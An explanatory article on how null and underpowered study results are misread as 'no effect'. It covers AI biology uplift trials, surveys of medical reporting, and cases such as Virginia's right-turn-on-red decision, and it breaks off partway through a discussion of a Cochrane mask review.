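# Explaining null and underpowered results to non-specialist decision-makers

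## What a null result is and what a decision-maker asks of it

A null result is a comparison that did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance. Researchers usually report it in a phrase such as "no significant difference between the groups". It can occur because the treatment, policy or tool has little or no effect, or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect a substantial one. Null results are common in medicine and public health, and since 2024 they have also appeared in experiments on whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help people with dangerous biology. The people who act on such findings are ministers, legislators, officials and company executives, along with the journalists who brief them. Few of them are statisticians, so someone has to tell them which explanation applies, or that it isn't known.

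### Six successes against three

Suppose researchers give 40 people the same practical task. They randomly assign 20 to use a new software tool and 20 to work without it. Six people with the tool succeed, compared with three without it.

The success rates are 30% and 15%. The risk difference is 15 percentage points (30 minus 15), and the risk ratio is 2.0 (30 divided by 15). The word "risk" comes from medicine, where researchers mostly count deaths and illnesses, but here it means the rate of success. The difference and the ratio are both effect estimates, the best single guesses about what the tool does based on the data. A reader needs both, because "doubled" would also describe a rise from 1% to 2%, which is one extra success per hundred people.

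Some of the gap could be luck. Perhaps the same nine people would have succeeded with or without the tool, and six of them happened to draw it. If so, and the researchers redrew the lots many times, about 45% of the draws would give a split of six against three or a more lopsided one, in either direction. Statisticians call this chance variation, and the 45% is the p-value, which is how often data at least this far from "no effect" would arise if there were no effect and the test's assumptions held. This figure comes from Fisher's exact test. Another common method, the chi-squared test, gives 0.26 on the same numbers, so a p-value from 40 people is only a rough guide.

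*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), a catalogue of 25 misreadings, points out that the assumptions include the conduct of the researchers, who must not have chosen this analysis because of its result. The figure of 0.45 is also not the probability that the tool is useless. The calculation assumes that the tool is useless, so it cannot also show how likely that is.

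Most researchers compare the p-value with a significance threshold that they fix in advance, usually 0.05, and call the result significant only if the p-value is at or below it. No mathematical rule requires 0.05. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, begins with the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach the number because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught it to them. In the invented study, three people without the tool succeeded, so at least ten of the 20 tool users would have had to succeed to bring the p-value under 0.05. Only six did, so the result is null.

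A researcher can test the data against any effect size, not only zero: a loss of 5 points, for example, or a gain of 10 or 30. The values with p-values above 0.05 form the 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For the invented study, the interval runs from about 10 points worse with the tool to about 40 points better or, as a risk ratio, from about 0.6 to about 7. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

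That range includes both zero and a doubling. The doubling fits the data better because it is what the researchers observed. Greenland and colleagues make the same point about a p-value of 0.70, which many authors wrongly take as evidence of no effect. Zero is compatible with such data, but other effect sizes are more compatible.

The last idea is power, the chance that a study would give a significant result if the true effect had a stated size. Suppose the tool raises success from 15% to 30%. A study with 20 people in each group would come out significant about 12% of the time. Reaching 80%, the usual target, would take around 135 people in each group. The smaller study would give a null result about 88 times out of 100 if the tool doubles success, and about 98 times out of 100 if it does nothing, so a "not significant" result from a study that small barely helps to tell the two cases apart.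 Kuhn, in a blog post on misread studies, compares this to a sign over a front door. A large sign reading "Ben lives here" would be strong evidence of the occupant's name, but a missing sign is hardly evidence of anything, because almost nobody puts one up.

Real trials can be weaker still. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a comparison of the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators reported a calculation that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. That gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, no better than if the treatments were identical. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.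 Altman and Bland also cite a survey of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with p-values above 0.1. Only 30% of those trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Altman and Bland want doctors to stop calling such trials "negative".

### Two questions that sound alike

A significance test measures how compatible the data are with an effect of exactly zero. A decision-maker wants to know whether the effect is large enough to act on and how certain that is, but statistical significance doesn't establish either. A trivial effect can be significant in a very large study, and in a small study a large effect can be, as Greenland and colleagues put it, "drowned in noise".

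Suppose an official must decide whether to restrict the invented tool, and would do so if it added 10 points or more to people's success rate. That figure is the smallest effect that would change the decision, and it comes from the official's judgment about harm and cost. With 20 people a side, the interval includes both effects the official would ignore and effects that would call for immediate action. Now suppose the researchers had tested 2,000 people a side and seen 318 successes against 300. The p-value is practically the same, about 0.46, so a press officer could truthfully report "no significant difference" for either study. But the interval now runs from roughly 1 point worse to 3 points better, well short of 10 points, so the official can reasonably leave the tool alone.

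"How sure are you?" is harder to answer. The official wants a probability, such as "there is a one in five chance that this tool adds more than 10 points", and neither a p-value nor a confidence interval provides one. A credible interval does, because it is the range that contains the effect with a stated probability, given the data, the model and a prior. The prior is an explicit starting view of how large the effect is likely to be, and Greenland and colleagues note that it is a further assumption. People who start with different priors can get different probabilities from the same 40 results.

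The default after a null result also depends on the decision. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. If a weak trial missed a real benefit, patients stay on the old treatment and go without that benefit. When the question is whether something harms the public, doing nothing leaves people exposed, and Altman and Bland doubt that an absence of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing. The invented tool could involve either kind of decision. If the task is passing a nursing exam, the college saves its money after a null result. But a government may conclude from the same numbers that it has nothing to worry about when the task is a step toward making a pathogen.

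### Uplift studies and red-team studies

Research on language models and dangerous biology falls on the hazard side. In this field, uplift is how much people's performance improves when they have a language model in addition to other resources, usually the internet. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have a language model with people who do not. Most are randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people to groups at random so that the groups differ only by chance and in access to the model. The invented study is a small example of such a trial.

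The word "uplift" causes confusion. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in running such studies, calls it a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. Institutions also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute had in mind what bad actors might do with it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used the word for the difference between one version of a model and the next. A legislator who receives two reports of "no uplift" may therefore have answers to two different questions.

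In a red-team study, people play an adversary to find out what harm a system could help cause. The aim depends on who is funding the study. *How to improve AI red teaming*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, contrasts commercial developers, who may be looking for false or banned outputs, with national security bodies, which look for harm on the scale of a society. One success proves that a danger exists, but it does not show how much the model added to what a search engine would have provided, or for how many people. For that reason, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, do not think red-teaming is enough by itself to establish uplift (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Some experiments combine red-teaming with a comparison group by having participants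 play adversaries and giving the model to only some of them.

Uplift studies tend to be small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, on subjects from software to medicine, had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Most of the earlier weapons studies that Gupta and colleagues list had between 8 and 153 participants. Their own study, run for Amazon, had 527, which is large for the field, but they divided those people among four types of weapon and three experimental groups, which left between 35 and 49 in each combination.

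Vetting is part of the reason samples are small. The Amazon team invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. The team checked each registrant by hand because the study called for people with only a little scientific training, and 527 usable participants remained. Other studies need people who are harder to find, and Paskov and colleagues report that researchers sometimes settle for a smaller, more carefully chosen sample to keep results steady or keep participants from dropping out.

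Money and time matter too, though perhaps less than outsiders suppose. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post from an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that the 153-person laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 a participant, and took four people's dedicated work for over a year. The author, who helped run the trial, nevertheless names skilled staff as the main barrier and says that most of the costs are fixed. If so, the next trial could be larger without costing proportionally more. Speed is a harder limit, because developers released four new leading models while this trial was running, and a bigger study that takes longer risks producing results about a model that people have stopped using.

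The danger of the knowledge itself also makes large studies difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, notes that researchers may need to give participants a version of the model without its safeguards to learn the most it can do. They would not want to give that version to a thousand volunteers. Secrecy also makes it hard to pool small studies, which is the usual remedy in medicine. The researchers behind three of the 16 studies in the interviews did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons, and published accounts often leave out the methods. As a partial solution, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government AI safety institutes hold study plans in access-controlled registries and have independent reviewers check the methods before any data are collected.

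Researchers disagree about which error such studies should mainly guard against. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. It says that underpowered designs, those with too little power to detect the smallest effect that matters, dominate the literature, and it calls for at least 95% power at the usual threshold of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which protects against false alarms. With the same number of participants, the stricter threshold lowers power and produces more null results. When the possible harm is catastrophic, avoiding missed dangers seems the right priority, but it takes far more participants than most of these studies have had.

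### The people who have to use the answer

Laws and company policies now bring these results to non-specialists. Paskov and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and statutes in New York and California that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Developers have also promised to tie release decisions to risk thresholds. So an executive may read an uplift result days before a launch, an official may read it in a compliance file, and a minister may hear a two-line summary from an adviser who read about it in a newspaper.

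Many decision-makers want a yes or a no, and METR's author says that messy evidence does not fit that demand well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report of a small pilot, argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go choice that needs one unambiguous answer, so researchers should describe in detail how a model changes what people do. That may hold for a regulator drafting guidance, but it is less help to an executive with a release date, who will either release the model or not, whatever the report contains.

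Similar results can reach decision-makers in very different wording. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) called its measured uplift too small to be conclusive. That same month, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a RAND team that also had a null result announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack.

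## How often "no significant difference" is read as "no effect"

Altman and Bland want doctors to stop calling trials with null results "negative", because the word implies that the treatments turned out to be the same. In a clinic, a negative test generally means that the patient does not have the disease, so a reader will probably take a "negative trial" to mean that the treatment does not work. The health researcher Iain Chalmers, whom Altman and Bland cite, proposed in 1985 that the term be outlawed. Nineteen of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had null results, although together the 24 trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

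Officials are more likely to encounter the same mistake as the phrase "there is no evidence that A causes B". Altman and Bland suggest first asking whether anyone has looked. If nobody has, the statement is true but uninformative. If there are data, the listener should ask how strong the association is and how wide the confidence interval is, because studies of small risks tend to produce wide intervals.

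### What surveys of journals have found

Several teams have counted how often a null result is reported as "no effect" in published papers. Alderson and Chalmers (2003) counted such claims in abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which pool the available trials of a treatment. Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Claims of ‘no difference’ or ‘no effect’*, repeated the count for reviews published in 2017. Gates and Ealing (2019), in *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials*, and Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, examined individual trials with null results in leading medical journals. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of psychology articles.

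| Survey | Texts examined | What counted as a misreading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alderson and Chalmers | 1,212 Cochrane abstracts, 2001–02 | An unqualified "no difference" or "no effect" | 259 (21.3%) |
| Marson Smith and colleagues | 460 Cochrane abstracts, 2017 | The same two claims | 36 (7.8%) |
| Marson Smith and colleagues | 218 abstracts of other systematic reviews, 2017 | The same two claims | 13 (6.0%) |
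| Gates and Ealing | 120 treatment comparisons from 94 trials, 2016–17 | A conclusion that the treatment had no benefit | 65 (54.2%) |
| Hemming and colleagues | 50 trial abstracts, 2017–20 | A conclusion suggesting no difference | 28 (56%) |
| Murphy and colleagues | 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021 | Any wording that implies the effect is absent | About 81% |

The shares range from 6% to 81%, largely because the teams counted different things. Marson Smith and colleagues looked for only two claims, and they report that 9 of Gates and Ealing's 120 comparisons (7.5%) were at fault by that narrow rule. Gates and Ealing's own figure is 54% because they also counted wordings such as "no treatment benefit", which a busy reader would take the same way.

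The fall in Cochrane abstracts from 21% to 8% is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Marson Smith and colleagues think reviewers have become more careful, but say their own stricter method may explain some of the drop. While reading, they collected 71 other phrases that most of a panel of six experienced colleagues judged unacceptable, including "does not affect" and "no more common". Authors may have learned to avoid two phrases while still treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

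The psychology figure is probably at the high end for similar reasons. Murphy and colleagues counted soft statements such as "the groups were similar" as errors. When an article discussed a null result several times, they coded the passage that best revealed what its authors believed, which was very often the mistaken one. Two coders agreed on whether a passage was a misreading about 79% of the time when they worked on the same passage, and 70% of the time when each picked one independently. Only about 5% of the articles discussed in any detail the possibility that a real effect had gone undetected, a finding that depends less on the coders' judgment.

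The mistake tends to appear late in a paper. In the results sections of the abstracts that Gates and Ealing read, authors were mostly careful. They restated the figures without comment for 58 of the 120 comparisons and reported no statistically significant difference for another 38. The claims of no benefit came in the conclusions, where only three of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty. Yet 84% of the reports had given both a p-value and a confidence interval, so most authors had the necessary information and did not use it.

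Hemming and colleagues found the same pattern. Of their 50 abstracts, 48 gave a confidence interval, and one said in its conclusion that the question was still open. Another 19 concluded only that the result was not significant, which they call technically correct but arguably uninformative. They illustrate the more serious mistake with ORBITA, a trial that compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with angina. Treated patients could exercise for about 17 seconds longer than those given the placebo, with a confidence interval from 9 seconds less to 42 seconds more. That range includes the 30-second gain the trial was designed to detect, but the abstract concluded that the procedure did not increase exercise time more than a placebo.

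Hemming and colleagues suggest that investigators, editors, doctors and patients all want definite answers, and that this pushes authors toward definite statements. Some editors also insist on the words "not significant" to stop authors from exaggerating a borderline result, but readers still don't learn which effects the trial has ruled out.

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) reported that this misreading appears in "about 50 per cent" of research papers and conference presentations, and the figure has circulated since. The article attributes it to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), published in *PNAS*. But that paper is a short argument for equivalence testing, a way of checking whether an effect is too small to matter, and contains no survey and no such percentage. A University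 of Oxford press release credits the figure only to unnamed "sources". For medical trials, the counts by Gates and Ealing and by Hemming and colleagues are better evidence for "about half".

Tomek told Times Higher Education that when a paper reports not detecting a significant difference, later papers that cite it may shorten this to "there was no difference". A reader can check the first paper's claim against its data, but few will trace a one-line citation back to the original. The surveys in the table looked at how authors describe their own results, so they would miss any distortion introduced by later citations.

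### When "no effect" is roughly right

Most of these surveys judged wording alone. Hemming and colleagues say that they did not check whether the confidence intervals justified the claims, and that some of the 28 conclusions of "no difference" may have been correct. Some of the trials may have been large enough to rule out any worthwhile benefit, like the invented study with 2,000 people in each group.

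In *Interpretation of confidence intervals in clinical trials with non-significant results*, Gewandter, McDermott and colleagues (2017) examined 247 trials published in six leading medical journals in 2014 and found 99 with no significant result on the main outcome. For 78 of these, they could compare the confidence interval with a benchmark. In 18 cases, the benchmark was the size of effect that the trial's authors had stated would matter to patients. In the other 60, it was the planned effect, which the investigators had assumed when calculating how many patients to recruit.

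In 50 of the 78 trials (64%), the interval excluded the benchmark, so a conclusion of "no important effect" was at least defensible. Another 22 trials were inconclusive, and only four of those papers said that the trial could not rule out a meaningful effect. Most papers did not treat a weak result as a strong one, because most of the results were fairly strong. But when the result was weak, about four in five papers failed to say so.

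Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, argue that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" has led researchers to treat every null result as uninformative. They measured the evidence by using a likelihood ratio to compare how well the data fit two specific claims: that the treatment has no effect, and that it has the planned effect. A ratio of 100 means the data support "no effect" 100 times as strongly as the planned effect, and a ratio below 1 means they support the planned effect more.

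The calculation uses only the estimate, its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary if the study were repeated) and the planned effect. *z* is the estimate divided by the standard error, and *A* is the planned effect divided by the standard error. The natural logarithm of the ratio is then *A*²/2 − *zA*.

The two invented studies of a software tool had almost identical p-values, 0.45 and 0.46, but very different likelihood ratios for the 10-percentage-point gain the official cared about. In the study with 20 people a side, the standard error is about 13 points, so *z* is 1.15 and *A* is 0.77. The likelihood ratio is about 0.55, so the data fit a 10-point gain nearly twice as well as no effect. In the study with 2,000 people a side, the standard error is about 1.1 points, *z* is 0.79 and *A* is 8.75. The likelihood ratio favors no effect over a 10-point gain by more than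 ten trillion to one.

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron applied the method to 169 null results from 130 trials that six leading journals published in 2021. The ratio favored "no effect" by more than 10 to 1 in 117 results (69%), by more than 100 to 1 in 88 (52%), and by more than 1,000 to 1 in 50 (30%). It favored the planned effect in only 15 (9%). The ratios correlated only weakly with the p-values (0.16).

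With a ratio of 100, someone who began with even odds between the two claims should end up 99% confident in "no effect", and someone who gave the treatment a 90% chance of working as planned should end up about 92% confident that it does not. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron think that research on such a treatment should probably stop. So for about half of the null results in these journals, it would also be wrong to tell a minister that "the study was inconclusive", and doing so could keep public money going to a treatment that does not work as hoped.

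Reviews using different methods agree fairly well on how many null results in medicine are inconclusive. The confidence interval included the benchmark effect in 22 of Gewandter and colleagues' 78 trials (28%) and in 39 of Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's 169 results (23%). In *Clinical significance in pediatric oncology randomized controlled treatment trials*, a review of childhood cancer treatments, 12 of 47 non-significant comparisons (26%) could still have been clinically important, and the reviewers rated the other 35 "definitely not" clinically important. About a quarter seems a reasonable working figure for published medical trials with null results.

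That figure is probably too low for a decision-maker's purposes, because the planned effect is often larger than the smallest effect that matters. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron concede that investigators may plan for an unrealistically large effect to justify a sample they can afford. Hemming and colleagues say that investigators mostly choose these targets for feasibility, and that the targets are usually much larger than the effects trials find. A trial that rules out an inflated target effect may not rule out a smaller benefit that patients would still want.

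Two trials in Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's sample show how much the target matters. One tested the drug celecoxib in colon cancer, and the other a way of monitoring patients with heart failure. Both reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly bad outcomes occur in the two groups, with values below 1 favoring the treatment. The results were nearly the same, at 0.89 (interval 0.76 to 1.03) for celecoxib and 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05) for monitoring. But the cancer investigators had planned for a hazard ratio of 0.79 and the heart investigators for a more ambitious 0.70. The likelihood ratio was about 1 for celecoxib, so the trial did not favor either claim, and 9.6 for monitoring, which is close to what statisticians call strong evidence of no effect. With the same data but the cancer trial's target, the heart trial's likelihood ratio would have been about 0.7, slightly in favor of the treatment.

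*The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, by Jack Fitzgerald, re-examined 135 claims of "no effect" from 81 recent articles, using an effect small enough to ignore as the benchmark. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind the average claim failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was negligible. Economics differs from medicine, so the benchmark can't explain the whole gap between these figures and "about a quarter". Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an effect smaller than the investigators hoped for is too small to matter.

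The reassuring results also come mostly from large studies. The median trial in Hemming and colleagues' review had 694 participants, about six times the median for the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. If a trial has 90% power to detect its planned effect and the estimate is exactly zero, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 190 in favor of "no effect". With 80% power, the ratio is about 50. In the invented study with 20 people per group, an estimate of exactly zero would favor "no effect" over a doubling of the success rate by a ratio of only about 2. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's finding is therefore good evidence about large medical trials, but it gives little support for reading a small uplift study as proof of safety.

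### Blaming the sample size

Authors can also make the opposite mistake. In *Listen to the data when results are not significant*, Hewitt, Mitchell and Torgerson (2008) describe researchers who keep supporting a treatment after a null result they dislike, and who blame the result on low power. That explanation is sometimes right, and a reader can check it by seeing whether the confidence interval still includes a worthwhile benefit. If it does not, a larger trial is unlikely to show one, and if most of the interval is on the side of harm, the treatment may be harmful.

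Gewandter and colleagues found two papers in which the researchers said they could not rule out a meaningful effect, even though their confidence intervals excluded the effect their trial was designed to detect. This could be commendable caution, since a smaller effect might still matter to patients, or it could be reluctance to give up on a treatment. A reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

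The problem seems worse in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is no worse than the standard one by more than an agreed margin. A null result in such a trial means the new treatment may be unacceptably worse. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 52 cancer trials with this outcome and judged 75% of the reports misleading. Such reporting was more common when the treatment was novel and less common when a for-profit company had paid for the trial. In *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials*, a review of 115 trials, none of the 12 with a non-inferiority or equivalence design referred to its margin when interpreting the result.

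The picture is more favorable in heart medicine. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* compares authors' conclusions with the numbers in trials that had null results. In 18 trials, the authors concluded that the treatment was better despite the null result. In 12 of these, both the estimate and the favorable end of the interval were large enough to be potentially meaningful. In another 16 trials, the authors preferred the control treatment, and only one of those had numbers that promising. These authors generally seem to have considered the size of the effect as well as the significance threshold. But two of the 18 favorable conclusions were supported by neither the estimate nor the interval, and most null results, even promising ones, don't justify a firm claim of superiority.

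An author's preferred answer probably influences which mistake the author makes. Someone testing a hoped-for cure has a motive to call a null result underpowered. If the study is of a suspected hazard, the company selling the product benefits from reading the null result as "no effect", while a campaigner against the product benefits from saying the study was too small. Judging either claim requires looking at the confidence interval.

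### How researchers read null results

Experiments on researchers cast doubt on the claim that scientists know how to interpret statistics and can ignore an author's loose phrasing. One reader of the *Times Higher Education* article made that claim in a comment calling critics of "no difference" puritanical.

In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) gave researchers, including *New England Journal of Medicine* authors, a short description of an invented trial. Cancer patients lived for an average of 8.2 months in one group and 7.5 months in the other. Some researchers saw a p-value of 0.01 and others saw 0.27. McShane and Gal then asked which group had lived longer on average, counting only the people in the study. The answer is the first group whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. Yet many of those who saw 0.27 answered that the groups did not differ or that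 it was impossible to tell. In a 2017 follow-up, McShane and Gal found that statisticians were prone to similar errors.

McShane and Gal changed only the p-value, so it must have caused the difference in the answers. The experiment does not show how researchers behave when they have a full paper and time to read it. The stakes also mattered. The threshold had less influence, though still some, when McShane and Gal asked people to choose between treatments, especially for themselves. An official who asks an expert "which would you pick?" may therefore get a better answer than one who asks "was there a difference?"

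Researchers also tend to think less of studies with null results. Chopra and colleagues (2024), in *The Null Result Penalty*, showed economists descriptions of studies that were alike in sample size and precision but differed in whether the main result was null. The economists rated the null versions as less publishable, lower in quality and less important. They also wrongly thought the null estimates were less precise. Fitzgerald (2024), in a talk on equivalence testing, links this penalty to publication bias, in which null results fail to reach journals. An official who relies on published papers may therefore miss a solid null result that would have been useful.

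These findings seem to conflict, since researchers treat null results as proof of absence and also distrust them. Both reactions can come from sorting studies by significance instead of asking which effect sizes each one rules out. The distrust can be justified on average, but it doesn't help anyone identify which null results are sound. Fitzgerald asked researchers to predict how often published null claims in economics would fail his tests, and the rate they predicted was about 23 percentage points higher than the rate they considered acceptable. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* concludes that this suspicion was relatively well placed.

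### How officials and the public read them

There is less evidence on officials, and it is less direct. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied officials, development practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They asked participants how effective they expected a program to be, showed them evaluation results and asked again. Participants changed their views more after good news than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect.

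Variance neglect would make null results especially easy to misread. An official who looks mainly at the central estimate would give a study of 40 people with an estimate near zero about as much weight as a study of 4,000 with the same estimate. The same official might also take six successes against three in an inconclusive study as proof that the tool doubles performance. These are inferences. The participants were judging development programs, and their attendance at a workshop on evaluation suggests that they knew more about evidence than a typical minister.

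Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government officials to value programs whose stated impact varied. The officials' valuations rose much less than proportionally with impact, and a sample of the general public was even less responsive. Simple decision aids, such as showing programs side by side, made valuations more responsive. The experiment tested responses to effect size, not uncertainty, but interpreting a null result requires judging both. Someone who reacts similarly to a gain of 2 points and a gain of 20 will struggle to say which gains a study needs to exclude.

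Neither experiment was designed to test how officials understand "there was no significant difference". *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, which offers guidance for officials, warns that a non-significant result may or may not be inconclusive. Such guidance records what experts think officials need to know, but it doesn't show what officials do when they receive a summary. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving officials two summaries with the same p-value, one from a small study and one from a large study, and asking what each rules out.

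The word "significant" can also confuse lay readers, because in ordinary English it means "important". Hemming and colleagues found that trial abstracts almost never made clear whether the word referred to statistics or to patients' health. A journalist who reads "no significant benefit" could reasonably report that any benefit was trivial, even when the confidence interval includes a large benefit.

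## Public decisions that leaned on null results

A misread null result does little harm until someone uses it to make a decision. In three well-documented cases, about traffic lights, face masks and a painkiller, readers can trace the mistake from the data to the decision. These cases became famous because later evidence or an official correction contradicted the first account. Officials who read a null result correctly attract no such attention, so famous cases cannot show how often the mistake occurs. The surveys of journals are a better guide to that.

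### Right turns on red

In early 1975, drivers in Virginia could turn right at a red light only where a sign allowed it, at fewer than one in ten approaches to traffic lights. The state's General Assembly wanted to save fuel and asked officials whether to keep, repeal or amend the rule. Parker, Jordan and colleagues reported the answer in *Right Turn on Red* (1976). Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, used the episode in *The harm done by tests of significance* (2004), which describes three occasions when significance testing led people to misread data.

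The Virginia team counted crashes at 20 intersections in the year before right-turn signs went up and the year after. They published no confidence intervals, so the ones in the table come from a standard calculation that treats crashes as independent chance events.

| Crashes | Before | After | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing injury | 43 | 60 | +40% | −6% to +106% |
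| Damaging property only | 265 | 277 | +5% | −12% to +24% |
| All | 308 | 337 | +9% | −6% to +28% |

Nobody died in either year. Traffic grew by about 5%, but after allowing for that growth, injury crashes were still up by about a third, with an interval from 10% fewer to nearly twice as many. None of these changes was statistically significant, and Parker and colleagues concluded that the signs "did not result in an increased accident experience", although the data were also compatible with a large increase in injuries.

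The team treated a fall in near misses differently. They counted 171 moments when a driver braked or swerved to avoid a collision before the signs, and 148 after. That change was not significant either, but they wrote in their abstract that near misses "are actually reduced".

The governor and legislature received the full report with a covering letter dated October 1, 1975, from the highway commissioner, Douglas Fugate, and the state's highway safety director, John Hanna. "We can discern no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians," they wrote, and a legislator could easily have read "significant" as "serious". The letter left out the injury counts and the researchers' warning that the results applied only to similar intersections, because local engineers had already judged the ones studied suitable for the maneuver.

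The cost-benefit analysis also used the null result. Parker and colleagues counted $437,800 a year in vehicle damage as a cost of the new rule but included nothing for injuries, because none of the ten crashes that definitely involved a right turn on red had hurt anyone. They estimated the net benefit at about $45 million over five years.

On January 1, 1977, Virginia began allowing drivers to turn on red unless a sign forbids it, according to VTRC's *The Impact of General Permissive Right and Left Turn on Red Legislation* (1978). The crash study was only one reason for the change. Twenty-seven states already had the rule by July 1975, and that December Congress made federal energy aid depend on state conservation plans, which helped to spread the rule. By 1980 every state had adopted it.

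Some other small studies had results in the same direction as Virginia's. Teaching slides posted by UTTRI (2018), the University of Toronto's transportation research institute, list four, which together counted 516 crashes where 461 would have been expected without the rule. The slides include only some of the studies, though, and Parker and colleagues cite studies in Oklahoma and Indiana in which total crashes fell. The slides also mislabel the number of people injured in Virginia, 69 and then 72, as property-damage crashes.

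Better evidence came from counting the crashes the rule was most likely to cause. In *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (1981), Preusser, Leaf and colleagues analyzed police records from New York, Ohio and Wisconsin. After the change, right-turning vehicles at traffic lights hit 43% to 107% more pedestrians and 72% to 123% more cyclists, depending on the state. In two-thirds of the pedestrian crashes on a red light, the pedestrian came from the driver's right. Drivers reported looking left for a gap in the traffic. In Virginia, hundreds of collisions of other kinds would have hidden any such increase.

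The size of the increase is still disputed. *Right-Turn-on-Red Laws and Motor Vehicle Crashes*, a 1984 review, estimated that pedestrian crashes rose by about 60% and cyclist crashes by about 100% at lights where drivers could turn right on red. Joksch (1982), in *Right-Turn-on-Red and Accidents*, reanalyzed an earlier estimate of a 21% increase in all right-turn crashes and got 14%.

Defenders of the rule point out that such crashes are rare. A paper in the archives of San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, cites a 1956 California study in which right turns on red accounted for 12 of 3,338 collisions. Compton and Milton (1994), in *Safety Impact of Permitting Right-Turn-On-Red*, told Congress that these turns were involved in about 0.05% of crashes in four states, and in at most 84 fatal crashes a year nationwide. Virginia's legislators might well have accepted some extra injuries to save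 three million gallons of fuel a year, but nobody presented the choice to them that way. Nearly 20 years later, Compton and Milton still described Virginia's result as "a small but statistically insignificant increase".

### Masks and the Cochrane review

In January 2023, Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated their Cochrane review of physical measures, such as masks and hand-washing, against respiratory viruses. According to Healio's *What a major review does and does not tell us about masks* (2023), the review covered 78 trials with 610,872 participants, and all but six of the trials took place before the COVID-19 pandemic.

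Fewer trials compared masks with no masks in the community. Six of them, with 13,919 participants, tested people for influenza or the COVID-19 virus. The risk ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.72 to 1.42), so the data were compatible with anything from 28% fewer infections to 42% more. Nine trials, with 276,917 participants, counted flu-like or COVID-like illness. Their risk ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.84 to 1.09).

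In these trials, researchers encouraged one group to wear masks and compared it with a group they had not encouraged. Many people in the first group didn't wear masks, and some in the second did. In the trial with the most weight in the community result, 42.3% of the first group wore masks, against 13.3% of the second. If a mask cut its wearer's risk by 30% and did nothing for anyone else, the first group would have only about 9% fewer infections than the second at those rates of wearing. Both intervals include a reduction of that size.

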